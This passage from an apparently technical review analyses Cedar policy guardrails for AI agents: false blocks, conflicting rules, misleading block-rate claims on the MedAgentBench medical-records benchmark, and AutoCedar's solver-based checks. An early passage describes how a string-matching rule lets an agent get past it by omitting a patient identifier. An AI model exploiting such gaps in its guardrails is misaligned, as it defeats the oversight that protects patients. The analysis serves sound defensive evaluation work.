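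Section 2.5 limits each session to one patient. The program treats the first patient whose identifier appears in the session as that patient. If the agent opens the wrong record first, the engine will block calls about the patient the doctor wants to discuss.

Some proxies depend on how software formats data. To check that a new entry names a patient, one rule searches the call's arguments for the text `"subject":{"reference":"Patient/` and blocks the write if the text is missing. If an agent puts the patient's name before the reference, as in `"subject":{"display":"Ann Lee","reference":"Patient/123"}`, the entry still identifies the patient, but the search fails and the engine blocks the write. Another rule blocks a lookup if the arguments contain `"patient_id":null`. Here a failed search lets the lookup through, so an agent that leaves out the identifier gets past the rule.

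Capitalization alone can cause a false block. The policy permits access to patient data for patient care, and the tool server accepts that purpose in any mix of upper and lower case. The Cedar rule requires lower case, so it rejects "Patient Care". Mondl and colleagues knew of the difference but kept the stricter rule because the recorded calls all use lower case.

Policies written in languages other than Cedar also use proxies. Palumbo and colleagues give a Datalog rule that blocks a message to an outside recipient if it depends on both an untrusted document and sensitive data. The engine gets these dependencies from a monitor, which records what an action *may* depend on. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's brochure and an internal budget, then emails the supplier to ask for a phone number. The email reveals nothing from the budget, but the engine blocks it if the monitor treats everything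 the agent has read as a possible influence. Treating possible influence as actual influence makes the engine less likely to miss leaks, but it also blocks some harmless messages.

### Conflicting rules for a service request

A service request is an order for something such as a scan or a consultation. Two of the published Cedar rules restrict its priority. The "stat-only" rule denies any stated priority except "stat":

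```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ToolCall::post_service_request", resource)
when { context.input has priority && context.input.priority != "stat" };
```

The "urgency" rule is the revised translation of section 5.5. In shortened form, it denies a stat order unless the user asked for urgency:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PreToolUse", resource)
when { context.tool == "post_service_request" &&
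       context.arguments like "*\"priority\":\"stat*" &&
       context has session &&
       context.session.user_specified_urgency == false };
```

The full version of the urgency rule also covers the values "urgent" and "asap". The table below shows how the two rules combine, assuming nothing else about the order is wrong and the program correctly detects whether the user asked for urgency.

| Priority in the order | User asked for urgency? | Stat-only rule | Urgency rule | Result |
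|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | No | No match | No match | Allowed |
| "routine" | No | Denies | No match | False block |
| "stat" | No | No match | Denies | Correctly denied |
| "stat" | Yes | No match | No match | Allowed |
| "urgent" | Yes | Denies | No match | False block |

The engine blocks every routine order that states its priority. If the agent writes "routine", the stat-only rule blocks the order, and if the agent changes the value to "stat", the urgency rule blocks it. The same order passes both rules if the agent omits the priority field, which is optional.

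The last row of the table shows a second problem. If a doctor asks for an urgent scan and the agent writes "urgent", the engine rejects the order. If the agent tries again with "stat", the order is accepted, because the program records only that the doctor asked for some kind of urgency. The rules thus push the agent towards a higher priority than the doctor requested, which section 5.5 was meant to prevent.

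The conflict arose because Claude Opus 4.7 copied the stat-only rule from the tool server, not because it mistranslated section 5.5. Mondl and colleagues state in a comment that nobody could derive the rule from the policy text, and they attribute it to the shape of the benchmark's data. The rule accurately transcribes the server's code, but it adds a prohibition that the written policy doesn't contain. It fired 280 times when they ran the rules on recorded trajectories.

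The hard critic would not detect the conflict, because neither rule is vacuous and together they still allow some service requests. To find the problem, someone has to try a routine order or check which priorities remain possible.

### How small errors accumulate

Deny-overrides gives every forbid rule a veto. Suppose that *n* forbid rules apply to a legitimate call, and that rule *i* wrongly matches it with probability e_i. If the errors are independent, the call succeeds only if it gets past every rule, which happens with probability (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n). The false-block rate per legitimate call is therefore

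1 − (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2)…(1 − e_n).

If twenty rules each wrongly block 0.5% of legitimate calls, and their errors are independent, the chance that a legitimate call is blocked is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. A task that takes ten legitimate calls involves 200 checks, so the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, each rule could wrongly block no more than about one legitimate call in 3,900.

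The 0.5% is an assumption, but twenty rules is realistic, since nineteen of the published Cedar rules can match a call that creates a service request. Fewer apply to a lookup because many concern only writes. So the sum should include only the rules that can match the given call.

Independence is also an assumption, and often a poor one. The rules for sections 2.4 and 5.1, for example, read the same confirmation field. If the program wrongly sets that field to false, both rules match, but the agent still suffers only one false block. Without any assumption about independence, the false-block rate for a call lies between two bounds:

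max(e_1, …, e_n) ≤ false-block rate ≤ min(1, e_1 + … + e_n).

The rate equals the lower bound if the other rules wrongly block only calls that the worst rule also wrongly blocks, and the upper bound if no two rules wrongly block the same call. For the twenty rules, the bounds are 0.5% and 10%, so the 9.5% obtained by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

The range for whole tasks is much wider. If the engine wrongly blocks 9.5% of calls, the share of ten-call tasks with at least one false block could be anywhere from 9.5%, if every affected task has all ten calls blocked, to 95%, if no task has more than one. Errors like those in the published rules are likely to cluster because they depend on the kind of request, not on chance. For example, the stat-only rule blocks every order marked "routine" but no order without a priority. A clinic whose agent always states the priority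 would have all its routine orders refused, while another clinic with the same rules might never notice a problem, so an average over the two would not describe either clinic.

Adding forbid rules makes false blocks more likely but false permits less likely. Suppose that a prohibited request should match two forbid rules, and that each independently misses it 5% of the time. If there is a catch-all permit and no other rule happens to match, the engine wrongly allows the request only when both rules miss it, which is 0.25% of the time. An extra forbid rule can never add a false permit or remove a false block. Each added prohibition therefore looks harmless or beneficial to an organisation that counts only the prohibited actions that get through, and not the legitimate actions that the engine refuses.

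### Unclear sources and strict policies

An unwelcome denial can come from an ambiguous policy rather than a translation error, because the translator has to choose one meaning. Suppose a shop allows refunds "for Gold customers or orders under $100 and within 30 days". If the 30-day limit applies to everyone, the rule is "(Gold or under $100) and within 30 days". If it applies only to the small orders, the rule is "Gold or (under $100 and within 30 days)". The two readings differ only for Gold customers whose orders are more than 30 days old. Denying them a refund is correct under the first reading and a false block under the second, and only the shop can decide which it meant.

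More often, the source contains too little information to support even two definite readings. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of AI agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no explicit requirements, and another 24% gave only general goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". They conclude that requirements are usually missing rather than ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarks may not resemble real companies' policies, but "retrieve only what's needed" has the same defect. To make such a sentence enforceable, a translator has to add something to it.

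Examples of the behaviour an organisation wants don't always show what a rule should say. Hong and colleagues hoped to derive written requirements from the test cases of existing benchmarks, but found that the cases conflicted. In CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark for agents that handle customer records, the agent must refuse one question about whether a sales lead is qualified, on privacy grounds, but answer another that differs only in phrases such as "considering recent discussions" and "after assessing recent discussions". No sensible privacy rule separates the two, so any such rule will be marked wrong on one of them. A false block on this benchmark may therefore be a mistake in its labels.

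An organisation can also knowingly choose an inexact rule. One airline policy forbids the agent to offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", without defining what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead block the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". They call this a weaker requirement, and it does leave the agent free to offer compensation in conversation. But it restricts the tools more than the original policy does. A customer who writes "I'd like compensation for the delay" has explicitly asked, but the tools stay blocked if the whole message must literally match that one word. Hong and colleagues treat the choice as an engineering decision about cost and remaining risk. The rule still blocks actions that the original policy allows, and these blocks are errors unless the airline adopts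 the new wording as its policy and tells customers what to type.

Finally, a rule can faithfully translate a policy that is too strict. The airline policy also states that the agent "cannot help" if a passenger has already flown any part of the trip. That stops people from claiming refunds for flights they have taken, but it also applies to someone whose return flight the airline has cancelled. An engine that blocks the agent from rebooking this passenger is correctly enforcing the policy as written, so this is not a false block.

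The medical-records policy may contain many such sentences, since no hospital wrote it. Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 draft 50 requirements from a description of the assistant and its tools, then added 38 from an automated hazard analysis, which examines how a system could cause harm. They automated the main steps to keep their own preferences out, and caution that the result may not match what practitioners would want. Searching for possible harms tends to produce prohibitions, and gives little reason to check what ordinary work each one would block.

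The limit of one patient per session, for example, reduces the risk that an agent writes one person's results into another person's record. But a midwife caring for a mother and her newborn needs both records, and the engine will deny access to whichever she opens second. If the engine has identified the first patient correctly, a better translation would not solve this, and the hospital would have to change the sentence in its policy.

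## What the coverage results on a medical-records benchmark show

Mondl and colleagues evaluated their pipeline on MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent looks up patients' records and enters measurements and orders. They describe the test as "evaluating on enforcement coverage rather than agent utility", so they did not measure how many legitimate tasks an agent can still complete under the rules. In their abstract, they claim that the translated rules cover "substantially more" of the written policy than earlier researchers' hand-coded rules.

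The main evidence offered for this claim is the block rate over a set of recorded runs, which is not a reliable measure of coverage. A single rule against all changes to a record would block a great many runs while covering almost none of the policy, and a faithful rule against something that agents never attempt would add to coverage without blocking anything.

### The policy and the recorded runs

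MedAgentBench tests agents' capability and came without a safety policy, so *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write one. In the version of the study that Mondl and colleagues used for comparison, the policy has 88 requirements, of which 50 were drafted by GPT-5.2 and 38 came from a hazard analysis. For that analysis, GPT-5 produced 5,138 candidate requirements, many of them redundant. The researchers drew 205 at random, had a model merge them into 77, drew 20 of those, split the 20 by hand into 43 single requirements and removed 5 duplicates. Another random draw would have produced a different policy, so the coverage of these 88 requirements is weak evidence about other medical policies.

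Hong and colleagues set aside 31 of the 88 because they weren't rules for the agent. These gave only background information, made demands on the surrounding software or assumed features that the tools lacked. The researchers judged that deterministic checks could guarantee 34 of the remaining 57. The benchmark already enforced one of these 34, and ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have. They hand-coded the other 23, which are the rules used in the comparison.

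They then ran a GPT-5 agent, with the whole policy in its system prompt, under three conditions. In the Raw condition, the agent had two general tools for sending web requests to the record system, GET to read and POST to write. In the Baseline condition, it had eight specific tools, one for each function of the record system. The Guardrail condition used the same eight tools and added the hand-coded checks, which rejected any call that broke one of the 23 requirements. In the Raw and Baseline conditions, the checks only recorded violations. A run counted as unsafe if it contained a violation or if the agent could not supply information that a check needed.

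The agent attempted the benchmark's 300 original tasks, none of which is designed to provoke a violation. Hong and colleagues also had a language model write 391 adversarial tasks, one for each combination of 17 scenarios and the 23 hand-coded requirements. In each adversarial task, the user seems to want something legitimate but tries to get the agent to break that requirement. Running the benchmark is expensive, so they used a random sample of 50 adversarial tasks.

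Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through Cedar. The recordings appear to come from the earlier study, because the conditions match and so do the run counts, except that the adversarial Guardrail set has 49 runs instead of 50. In a replay, the recording continues after the engine denies a call, so the agent can't react. In live use, according to Sondera, a denied agent receives a reason and can try a different approach. The paper doesn't define a blocked run exactly, but the term presumably means a run with at least one denied call. Some of these runs might still have ended well if the agent had been able to respond.

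### Counting the clauses

The paper doesn't state how many of the 88 requirements the Cedar rules cover, but the published rules allow a rough count. Apart from the catch-all permit, there are 39 rules, all prohibitions. According to their annotations, 19 come from the written policy and 20 from the code of the tool server that Hong and colleagues built. The 19 policy rules cite 17 different clauses, because sections 2.1 and 5.9 have two rules each.

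The lower figure of 17 doesn't refute the coverage claim, because it counts bullets in the policy document, while Hong and colleagues' figure of 23 counts single requirements. One bullet can hold several requirements. Section 5.9, for example, sets out the minimum content of three kinds of record. A comment in the Cedar files describes the document as "56 bullets across 8 sections". If those bullets contain all 88 requirements, the average is about 1.6 per bullet, and 17 average bullets would hold about 27 requirements, slightly more than 23.

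The estimate is crude. Some rules translate only part of their clause, so a cited clause may contain requirements that no rule enforces. Other clauses overlap. The rules for sections 5.2 and 5.11, and one of the two rules for section 2.1, search a new entry for nearly the same reference to a patient, and each fired four times in the replay. The rules for 2.4 and 5.1 read the same confirmation field. These five rules represent five clauses but only two distinct conditions. The Cedar total could be above or below 23, depending on how someone splits and merges the requirements.

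The earlier study also suggests a limit on how large the difference could be. Hong and colleagues hand-coded every requirement they considered enforceable, except one already in place and ten that needed medical expertise. The Cedar rules don't supply that expertise either. For instance, none specifies which dosage units suit which drug. Any large gain in coverage would therefore have to come mostly from requirements that the Cedar rules approximate but that the earlier researchers thought no deterministic check could guarantee. Section 3.4, "retrieve only what's needed", seems to be one. If coverage requires only that some rule represents each requirement, the invented limit of 50 records counts as full coverage of that section, whether or not 50 is sensible.

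The 20 server rules don't count towards what the automatic translation contributed, because Claude Opus 4.7 transcribed them from code. The hand-coded version also influenced some of the other 19 rules. The rule on dosing instructions is labelled as policy, but its comment describes a revision that made it match a three-part check in the earlier researchers' code "exactly". The rule on the purpose of access follows a check in the same server.

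Other comments record later revisions, such as a "cleanup" that made three overlapping rules more distinct. The published files are good evidence of which clauses Cedar can express, but weaker evidence of what a model produces from the policy and tool definitions alone, because the paper doesn't include the unrevised rules.

The claim of broader coverage may still be correct. A table listing each of the 88 requirements with its matching Cedar rule and hand-coded check would show whether it is.

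### Block rates in the six sets of runs

The table combines the two sets of results that Mondl and colleagues publish, and the last column is the difference between them. A run "with a write" contains at least one attempt to add something to a record.

| Tasks and tools | Unsafe by the hand-coded checks | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, runs with a write | Blocked, runs without a write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
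| Original, Raw | 39.0% | 30.3% (91 of 300) | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Original, Baseline | 23.0% | 57.7% (173 of 300) | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Original, Guardrail | 0.0% | 55.7% (167 of 300) | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial, Raw | 78.0% | 72.0% (36 of 50) | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial, Baseline | 62.0% | 82.0% (41 of 50) | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial, Guardrail | 0.0% | 85.7% (42 of 49) | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

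Mondl and colleagues write that Cedar's block rate is "consistently higher" than the unsafe rate because their rules cover more of the policy. This explanation is reasonable but partial. An agent that breaks 23 requirements in some runs will probably break others too, and broader rules should catch more of these violations. GPT-5 had the policy in its prompt and still broke at least one hand-coded requirement in 23% to 78% of the unguarded runs, so high block rates are not implausible in themselves.

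In both Raw rows, however, Cedar's rate is lower. On the original tasks, the hand-coded checks flagged 117 runs as unsafe and Cedar blocked 91, so Cedar missed at least 26 of the flagged runs. This is probably because most Cedar rules name specific tools that the Raw agent doesn't have. Only the two confirmation rules name the general POST tool, though a few others apply to any tool. At least 28 of the 117 flagged runs contained no write, and Cedar blocked only two such runs, so with the Raw tools the translated policy did little more than block writes.

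The Guardrail rows have a different problem, which is that Cedar's 55.7% and 85.7% may include runs where it denied only calls that the server had already rejected. No run in these rows counts as unsafe, because the server rejected every call that broke one of the 23 requirements. Mondl and colleagues conclude that Cedar's percentages must therefore measure violations of the rest of the policy. But a recording would normally still contain the rejected calls. Hong and colleagues describe agents that read the explanation for a rejection and tried again with a safer call. If Cedar denies the first call too, the run counts as blocked, although Cedar has caught nothing that the server missed. Such double counting is likely because 20 of the Cedar rules copy the server's own checks.

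The adversarial tasks are also a poor test of broader coverage, because each was written to provoke a violation of one of the 23 hand-coded requirements. In five of the 49 adversarial Guardrail runs, the agent refused the request on its own and so made no tool calls, though Mondl and colleagues describe all 49 as having "slipped past" the server's checks.

A separate table in the paper lists how often each rule fired. Rules labelled as coming from the policy fired 1,841 times and those from the server 917 times, so about a third of the firings did not come from translating the written policy. One call can set off several rules, so these counts don't give a block rate for the policy rules alone, and the paper doesn't report one. That rate might not be much lower than the overall block rate, since the two confirmation rules fired 416 times each, while the most active server rule, the stat-only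 rule, fired 280 times.

Ten of the 39 rules are missing from the table, presumably because they never fired. They include the only policy rules for sections 2.2, 5.5 and 5.8. These three clauses add as much to coverage as the confirmation clauses but nothing to the block rate.

It is unclear which runs the table covers. It lists 219 events that the engine allowed, but the engine left 499 runs unblocked across the six sets, and most of those should contain at least one allowed call. The counts show which rules were active, but they can't be used to calculate the share of calls that each rule denied.

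### Blocked lookups

Many MedAgentBench tasks only ask for information, but looking up a record is a tool call, which Cedar can deny. On the original tasks, Cedar blocked 94 of the 216 Baseline runs without a write (44%) and 82 of the 214 Guardrail runs without a write (38%). Mondl and colleagues call runs without a write "unblockable by construction" because Cedar can deny tool calls but not dialogue. That is true only of runs in which the agent makes no tool calls.

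Only six of the published rules can match a lookup. One of them, on multiple patient matches, never appears among the firings, and two others, on anonymous queries and on the purpose of access, fired 13 times between them. Nearly all the blocked lookups must therefore come from the remaining three:

- the ban on tool calls after an error (346 firings in all)
- the limit of 50 records (139)
- the limit of one patient per session (50)

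The error rule's missing exception and the invented limit on records could both cause false blocks here.

Whether a particular denial was correct depends on what happened in the run. An agent might look up a potassium result, get an error because a date is in the wrong format, correct the date and retry without telling anyone. The policy requires it to stop and report the failure, so denying the second lookup is correct. If the agent had reported the error and the user had asked it to retry, the same denial would be a false block. A query for 100 results is excessive when the user wants only the latest one, but it may be necessary for an average over several months. The paper doesn't report which of these situations the blocked runs resemble.

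The block rate can also change a lot with the design of the tools, even if the agent retrieves the same records. In the Raw condition, which used the same tasks and model, Cedar blocked only 2 of 211 runs without a write. The limit on records applies to the `_count` argument of four named tools. A Raw agent would put the same number in the address of a web request, which the rule doesn't check. The specific tools may also return errors more often, which would trigger the error rule more often.

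Replay could make the error rule look less restrictive than it is. In a recording, the lookup after an error ran, and if it succeeded, the program that maintains the session context may have cleared the error field. A live engine would have denied that lookup, so the field might never have cleared.

### Blocked writes

Cedar blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs with a write in every condition, and Mondl and colleagues present this as a stronger result than the overall rates. An invented rule shows why it is hard to interpret:

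```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"PreToolUse", resource)
when { context.tool like "post_*" };
```

This rule blocks every write, so it would score 100% in all six sets of runs, slightly better than the translated rules, which blocked 352 of 358. But a hospital couldn't use an agent under this rule to enter anything. To distinguish a good policy from this one, a test must include writes that the written policy allows and check whether the engine lets them through. The paper doesn't identify any such writes, and its main table marks a higher block rate as better even on the original tasks, where the user is asking for ordinary work.

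The technology magazine Open Source For You later overstated this result. Its article *Sondera Open Sources AI Agent Policy Enforcement Harness* reported that the system blocked "99 of 99 adversarial unsafe write attempts" in peer-reviewed testing. Two workshops had indeed accepted the work, but 99 is the number of adversarial runs with a write, not the number of write attempts. It adds the 34, 33 and 32 such runs in the three conditions, which reuse the same 50 tasks. The paper also doesn't establish that every write in those runs was unsafe, since an agent might decline the improper part of an adversarial request and correctly record the rest.

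The two confirmation rules, for sections 2.4 and 5.1, fired more often than any others. The agent's prompt contained the policy, which told it to obtain confirmation before writing, and the tasks gave the user a chance to confirm. Hong and colleagues used a second language model to play the user, gave it the patient's details and let it answer the agent. Had the user been unable to confirm, these rules would have blocked every write regardless of how the agent behaved, and the result would be an artefact of the test.

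The results suggest that some users confirmed. Six runs with a write passed Cedar, five in the Baseline condition and one in the Guardrail condition. The rule for section 5.1 denies any write unless the confirmation field is true, so the program must have detected a confirmation in these six runs. The rule requiring an allergy review provides similar evidence. It fired only three times, while a rule about missing drug codes fired on 63 medication orders. If both counts cover the same runs, an earlier user message had matched the allergy pattern in at least 60 of those orders. Either the simulated users often mentioned an allergy review or the pattern is easy to match by accident.

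The number of times the engine refused a write that the user had confirmed is unknown. Many of the 416 firings may be real violations, in which the agent wrote to a record without asking anyone. Others may come from the program that sets the confirmation field. This program is stricter than the policy about how the agent restates the patient's identity, and it looks for a confirmation only in the user's latest message. If a user confirmed an order and then asked an unrelated question in the next message, the engine would refuse the write.

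The Guardrail runs make the second explanation more plausible. According to comments in the Cedar files, the hand-coded server has its own confirmation step, in which the agent shows the record number and date of birth and the user replies "CONFIRM" before the write goes through. Writes that the server accepted should therefore have been confirmed, yet Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs with a write. Cedar would have blocked some of these runs over attempts that the server also rejected, and more under rules other than the confirmation rules. But if the program didn't recognise the server's confirmation step, the confirmation rules would have blocked properly confirmed writes.

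The agent completed about 67% of the original tasks in the Guardrail condition, or roughly 200, but Cedar allowed every call in only 133 runs. If both figures come from the same recordings, Cedar denied at least one call in 67 or more successful runs. These denials were not necessarily wrong, because the benchmark can count a task as successful even if the agent violated the policy.

### The range of possible false-block rates

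The missing information can be put in one equation. Let *v* be the share of runs in which the agent breaks the written policy, *m* the share of those runs that Cedar leaves unblocked, and *f* the share of the other runs, in which the agent keeps to the policy, that Cedar blocks. The block rate *b* is then

b = v(1 − m) + (1 − v)f.

Mondl and colleagues report only *b* of the four quantities, and it is 173/300 for the original Baseline runs. If the agent broke the policy in exactly those 173 runs, then *m* and *f* are both zero and the rules made no mistakes at this level. If the agent broke it only in the 69 runs that the hand-coded checks flagged, and Cedar caught all of them, then Cedar wrongly blocked 104 of the other 231 runs, and *f* is 45%. If Cedar missed some of the 69, *f* is higher.

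Neither case is likely. The first requires rules that never wrongly block an action, but several of the published rules are stricter than the policy. The second assumes that 23 checks can find every violation of a much longer policy, which Hong and colleagues never claimed. The false-block rate is therefore unknown, and the results don't show that it is high. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly narrow rules can make an agent useless, but they don't report comparing the denials in the 173 blocked runs with the written policy.

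## Comparing a translated policy with a known correct one

If someone already has a correct formal version of a policy, called a gold policy, a program can check a translation against it for every possible request at once. Organisations rarely have one, so most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers started with a gold policy, had a person or a model describe it in English, and asked a model to translate the description back into formal rules.

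### How a solver compares two policies

Cedar comes with a symbolic compiler, which turns a policy into a logical formula. The variables stand for the parts of a request, such as the username and the refund amount, and the formula is true for exactly those requests that the policy allows. Because one matching forbid rule defeats every permit, the formula has the form

(p₁ or p₂ or …) and not (f₁ or f₂ or …),

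where each p is the condition for a permit rule to match and each f is the condition for a forbid rule to match.

An SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches for values that make such a formula true, or proves that there are none. Let G be the set of requests that the gold policy allows, and S the permit set of the translation. The solver answers two questions:

- Does G \ S contain a request? The gold policy allows it and the translation denies it, so it is a false block.
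- Does S \ G contain a request? The translation allows it and the gold policy denies it, so it is a false permit.

For the shop that limits John's refunds to "$500 or less", the gold rule has `amount <= 500` and the translation has `amount < 500`. The first question becomes

(user = John and amount ≤ 500) and not (user = John and amount < 500).

Only a request from John for exactly $500 makes this true, so the solver returns it. The second question has no solution, because every amount below $500 is also at most $500. Test requests would reveal the error only if they included a refund of exactly $500.

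The two answers combine into the four outcomes that Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) list in *Quacky*, a paper about a tool of the same name for comparing cloud policies. With a gold policy on one side, they mean the following:

| | S \ G is empty | S \ G contains a request |
|---|---|---|
| **G \ S is empty** | Equivalent | False permits only |
| **G \ S contains a request** | False blocks only | Both errors |

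*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) traces these comparisons back two decades, to tools for an older policy language called XACML. AWS has long used a solver-based service, Zelkova, to compare its customers' access policies. The paper also describes a check that looks for a request that a prohibition covers but the correct policy grants. Its authors knew of no earlier report of how often prohibitions derived from prose pass such a check on public policies.

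A solver can compare only what the two policies do with a given request, not whether the values in that request are accurate. Suppose a gold policy and a translation both require `user_confirmed_allergy_check` to be true before a medication order. The solver will find them equivalent even if the program that sets this field misses half of the doctors' confirmations.

### How AutoCedar builds a target

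AutoCedar, Vatsa and colleagues' system, uses the solver without a gold policy. It first works out from the document which requests a correct policy must allow and which it must deny. A model writes the policy only after a reviewer has approved these requirements in small pieces.

The researchers demonstrate it on a six-sentence document about a musician who shares her new album through a web app. Band members and the producer may download any track, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans can stream each track after its release. The app must deny every other request. In the demonstration, Claude Haiku 5.5 did the writing and a model acted as the reviewer, though a person can take that role.

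AutoCedar splits the document into sentences and tags each one so that every later piece can cite its source. The model then proposes schema atoms, each declaring one piece of vocabulary, such as an action or an attribute. These choices already settle part of the policy's meaning. If the schema gave each user only a text field for their role, a rule could check only whether someone was a "band member", and members of any band could download the album. The model instead linked every track to its album, the album to its band and the band to a list of members, so a rule can check whether someone belongs to that specific band. The reviewer has to catch a bad choice at this stage, because later checks use only the approved vocabulary.

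Next, the model draws up an intent map, which records which requests each sentence affects. The sentence about the producer could add a second way to qualify for a download, or it could add a condition to the first, so that only a band member who is also the producer qualifies. The second reading would block the rest of the band. The map treats being a band member and being the producer as separate ways to qualify, and the embargo as a restriction on all downloads. It also records whether the document lists every permitted case. The album document does, since it denies everything it doesn't describe. When a document doesn't make this clear, AutoCedar asks the reviewer.

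For each sentence that sets a condition, the model then writes a condition atom, which is a single Cedar permit that expresses only that sentence. For the sentence about the producer, the condition is `principal.isProducer`. AutoCedar checks that the atom is valid, that it allows some requests but not all, and that it can't cause an error at run time. If the atom passes, the reviewer sees it in plain English beside the source sentence and approves or rejects it. If an atom needs vocabulary that the schema lacks, the model proposes the missing schema atoms, which also go to the reviewer.

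### Floors, ceilings and the repair loop

From the approved atoms, a program calculates floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow. There is one for each branch, and it combines the branch's own conditions with every restriction that applies. This is the floor for the producer, in shortened form:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"downloadTrack", resource)
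when { principal.isProducer && !resource.underEmbargo };
```

A ceiling limits what the final policy may allow. The ceiling for downloads allows only band members and the producer to download, and only tracks that are not under embargo. For each kind of request, the final permit set S must satisfy

L ⊆ S ⊆ U,

where L contains the requests in at least one floor and U contains those that every ceiling allows. In the album example L and U are the same, because the document lists every permitted case. If a list might be incomplete, only the restrictions become ceilings, and the policy can allow or deny any request that lies between L and U.

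Floors guard against false blocks. A policy that denies everything stays below every ceiling but fails every floor that contains a request. The Cedar pipeline of Mondl and colleagues has no equivalent of a floor. Its hard critic would reject rules that deny everything but accept rules that deny nearly everything.

Once the target is fixed, the model writes a full policy and the solver tests it against each floor and ceiling. If the policy fails a test, the model receives a "repair packet" with the failed check, a request that shows the error, and an instruction. The instruction is "loosen" if the policy denies a request in a floor and "tighten" if it allows one above a ceiling. The model has 20 attempts by default, and if they all fail, AutoCedar returns no policy.

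The first draft for the album passed every check, so the researchers removed its embargo rule by hand to show what a failure looks like. The solver then returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo, and the repair packet included an instruction to tighten the policy. In a run on the requirements for CyberChair, a system for managing academic conferences, the model's first draft had the opposite error: it stopped reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews. The solver caught this false block before anyone used the policy. The blocked request belonged to a floor, so the repair packet included an instruction to loosen the policy, and the second draft passed all 79 checks.

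Vatsa and colleagues point out that joining the floors together already gives a policy that meets any target AutoCedar calculates. The model therefore has a smaller role in this last stage than it appears to. It may write something shorter or easier to read, such as a single forbid rule for the embargo, but for an action with a complete list, the target alone determines which requests the policy allows.

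### When the reviewer approves a wrong atom

AutoCedar guarantees only that the policy matches the approved target, which may differ from what the organisation meant. Such a difference can cause a false block. In the album example, suppose the condition atom for streaming mistakenly requires the *album* to be released, although the document requires only the *track* to be. Fans should be able to stream a song released early as a single, but the wrong atom leaves it out of the floor. The ceiling excludes it too, because AutoCedar calculates both from the same atoms. If the model then wrote a correct policy, the solver would reject it, and the model would receive a repair packet with an instruction to tighten it.

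If the list of permitted cases were incomplete, the same mistake would have a milder effect. The song would still be missing from the floor, but no ceiling would exclude it, so the policy could allow or deny it. AutoCedar would no longer prevent the policy from wrongly blocking fans, but it wouldn't require the block either.

An atom that is too broad causes the opposite error. The atom `principal.isProducer`, which the reviewer approved in the demonstration, doesn't mention the album, so it also covers producers of other albums. Vatsa and colleagues use it to show how a correction works. If a reviewer decides that the sentence means only this album's producer, AutoCedar withdraws approval of that atom, adds the missing attribute to the schema, and recalculates the target. The other atoms stay approved. Someone still has to notice the problem, but the plain-English version of the atom may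 sound just like the sentence it came from.

### Results with AutoCedar

CedarBench, the researchers' own benchmark, has 221 tasks, 79 of them variations on official Cedar examples and 142 handwritten. Each comes with a schema and a ready-made target, so only the repair loop runs, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can derive the right target from English. GPT-5.5 met the target on every task in an average of 1.7 attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in an average of 2.5. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 84 when it saw the target but had only one attempt, on 94 when it could retry with the solver's raw output, and on all 100 with repair packets.

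A second test does involve deriving the target. The researchers wrote structured specifications for 200 cases in 43 application domains, and a program compiled each into a gold policy and schema. A language model then rewrote each specification in ordinary English. AutoCedar and a direct method, in which the model simply wrote the policy, both used GPT-6-Luna and received the English and the gold schema. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the gold policy in 178 cases (89%), and the direct method's was in 132 (66%).

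In three of AutoCedar's 22 failures, the run didn't finish. The other 19 policies met their targets, but the targets were wrong:

- In 16 cases, a floor included requests that the gold policy denies, which forced false permits.
- In two cases, a ceiling excluded requests that the gold policy allows, which forced false blocks.
- In one case, the target had both faults.

AutoCedar's targets forced false blocks in three of 197 finished policies (1.5%) and false permits in 17 (8.6%). The number of policies with false blocks could be higher, because a policy may also deny legitimate requests that lie between a floor and a ceiling. The paper doesn't break down the 68 failures of direct generation into false blocks and false permits, so it's unclear which error the extra steps prevent more often. The English in this test is also easier to translate than most real policies. It was rewritten from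 structured specifications, and Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that such text is more explicit than ordinary requirements documents.

The third test used real requirements documents, which have no gold policy. Other researchers had annotated the access rules in these documents, and Vatsa and colleagues turned the annotations into 316 requests with expected decisions. This time each method also had to write its own schema, so some requests used concepts that a schema couldn't express. For each method, the table gives the number of correct decisions out of the requests its schema could express.

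| Requirements document | Requests | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM course registration | 67 | 58 of 58 | 42 of 47 |
| CyberChair conference management | 41 | 31 of 31 | 16 of 17 |
| iTrust health records | 208 | 179 of 181 | 51 of 189 |
| Total | 316 | 268 of 270 | 109 of 253 |

Most of the gap in the totals comes from iTrust. On the other two documents, direct generation decided 58 of 64 expressible requests correctly (91%). Its schema for iTrust used generic resources and broad actions, which could express more requests than AutoCedar's schema but couldn't represent the distinctions the rules needed. A single bad schema can cause many wrong decisions, and three documents are too few to show how often that happens. If inexpressible requests count as failures, AutoCedar scores 85% overall and direct generation scores 34%.

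The paper doesn't report how many of the wrong decisions in this test were wrongly denied requests and how many were wrongly allowed. In a separate study, 14 people compared extracts from the two methods' policies and criticised the directly generated ones for overly broad permits. This suggests that some requests were wrongly allowed, but not how many. Vatsa and colleagues also haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with human reviewers, who might approve fewer wrong atoms than a model does, or more if they are in a hurry.

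### Other tests against known answers

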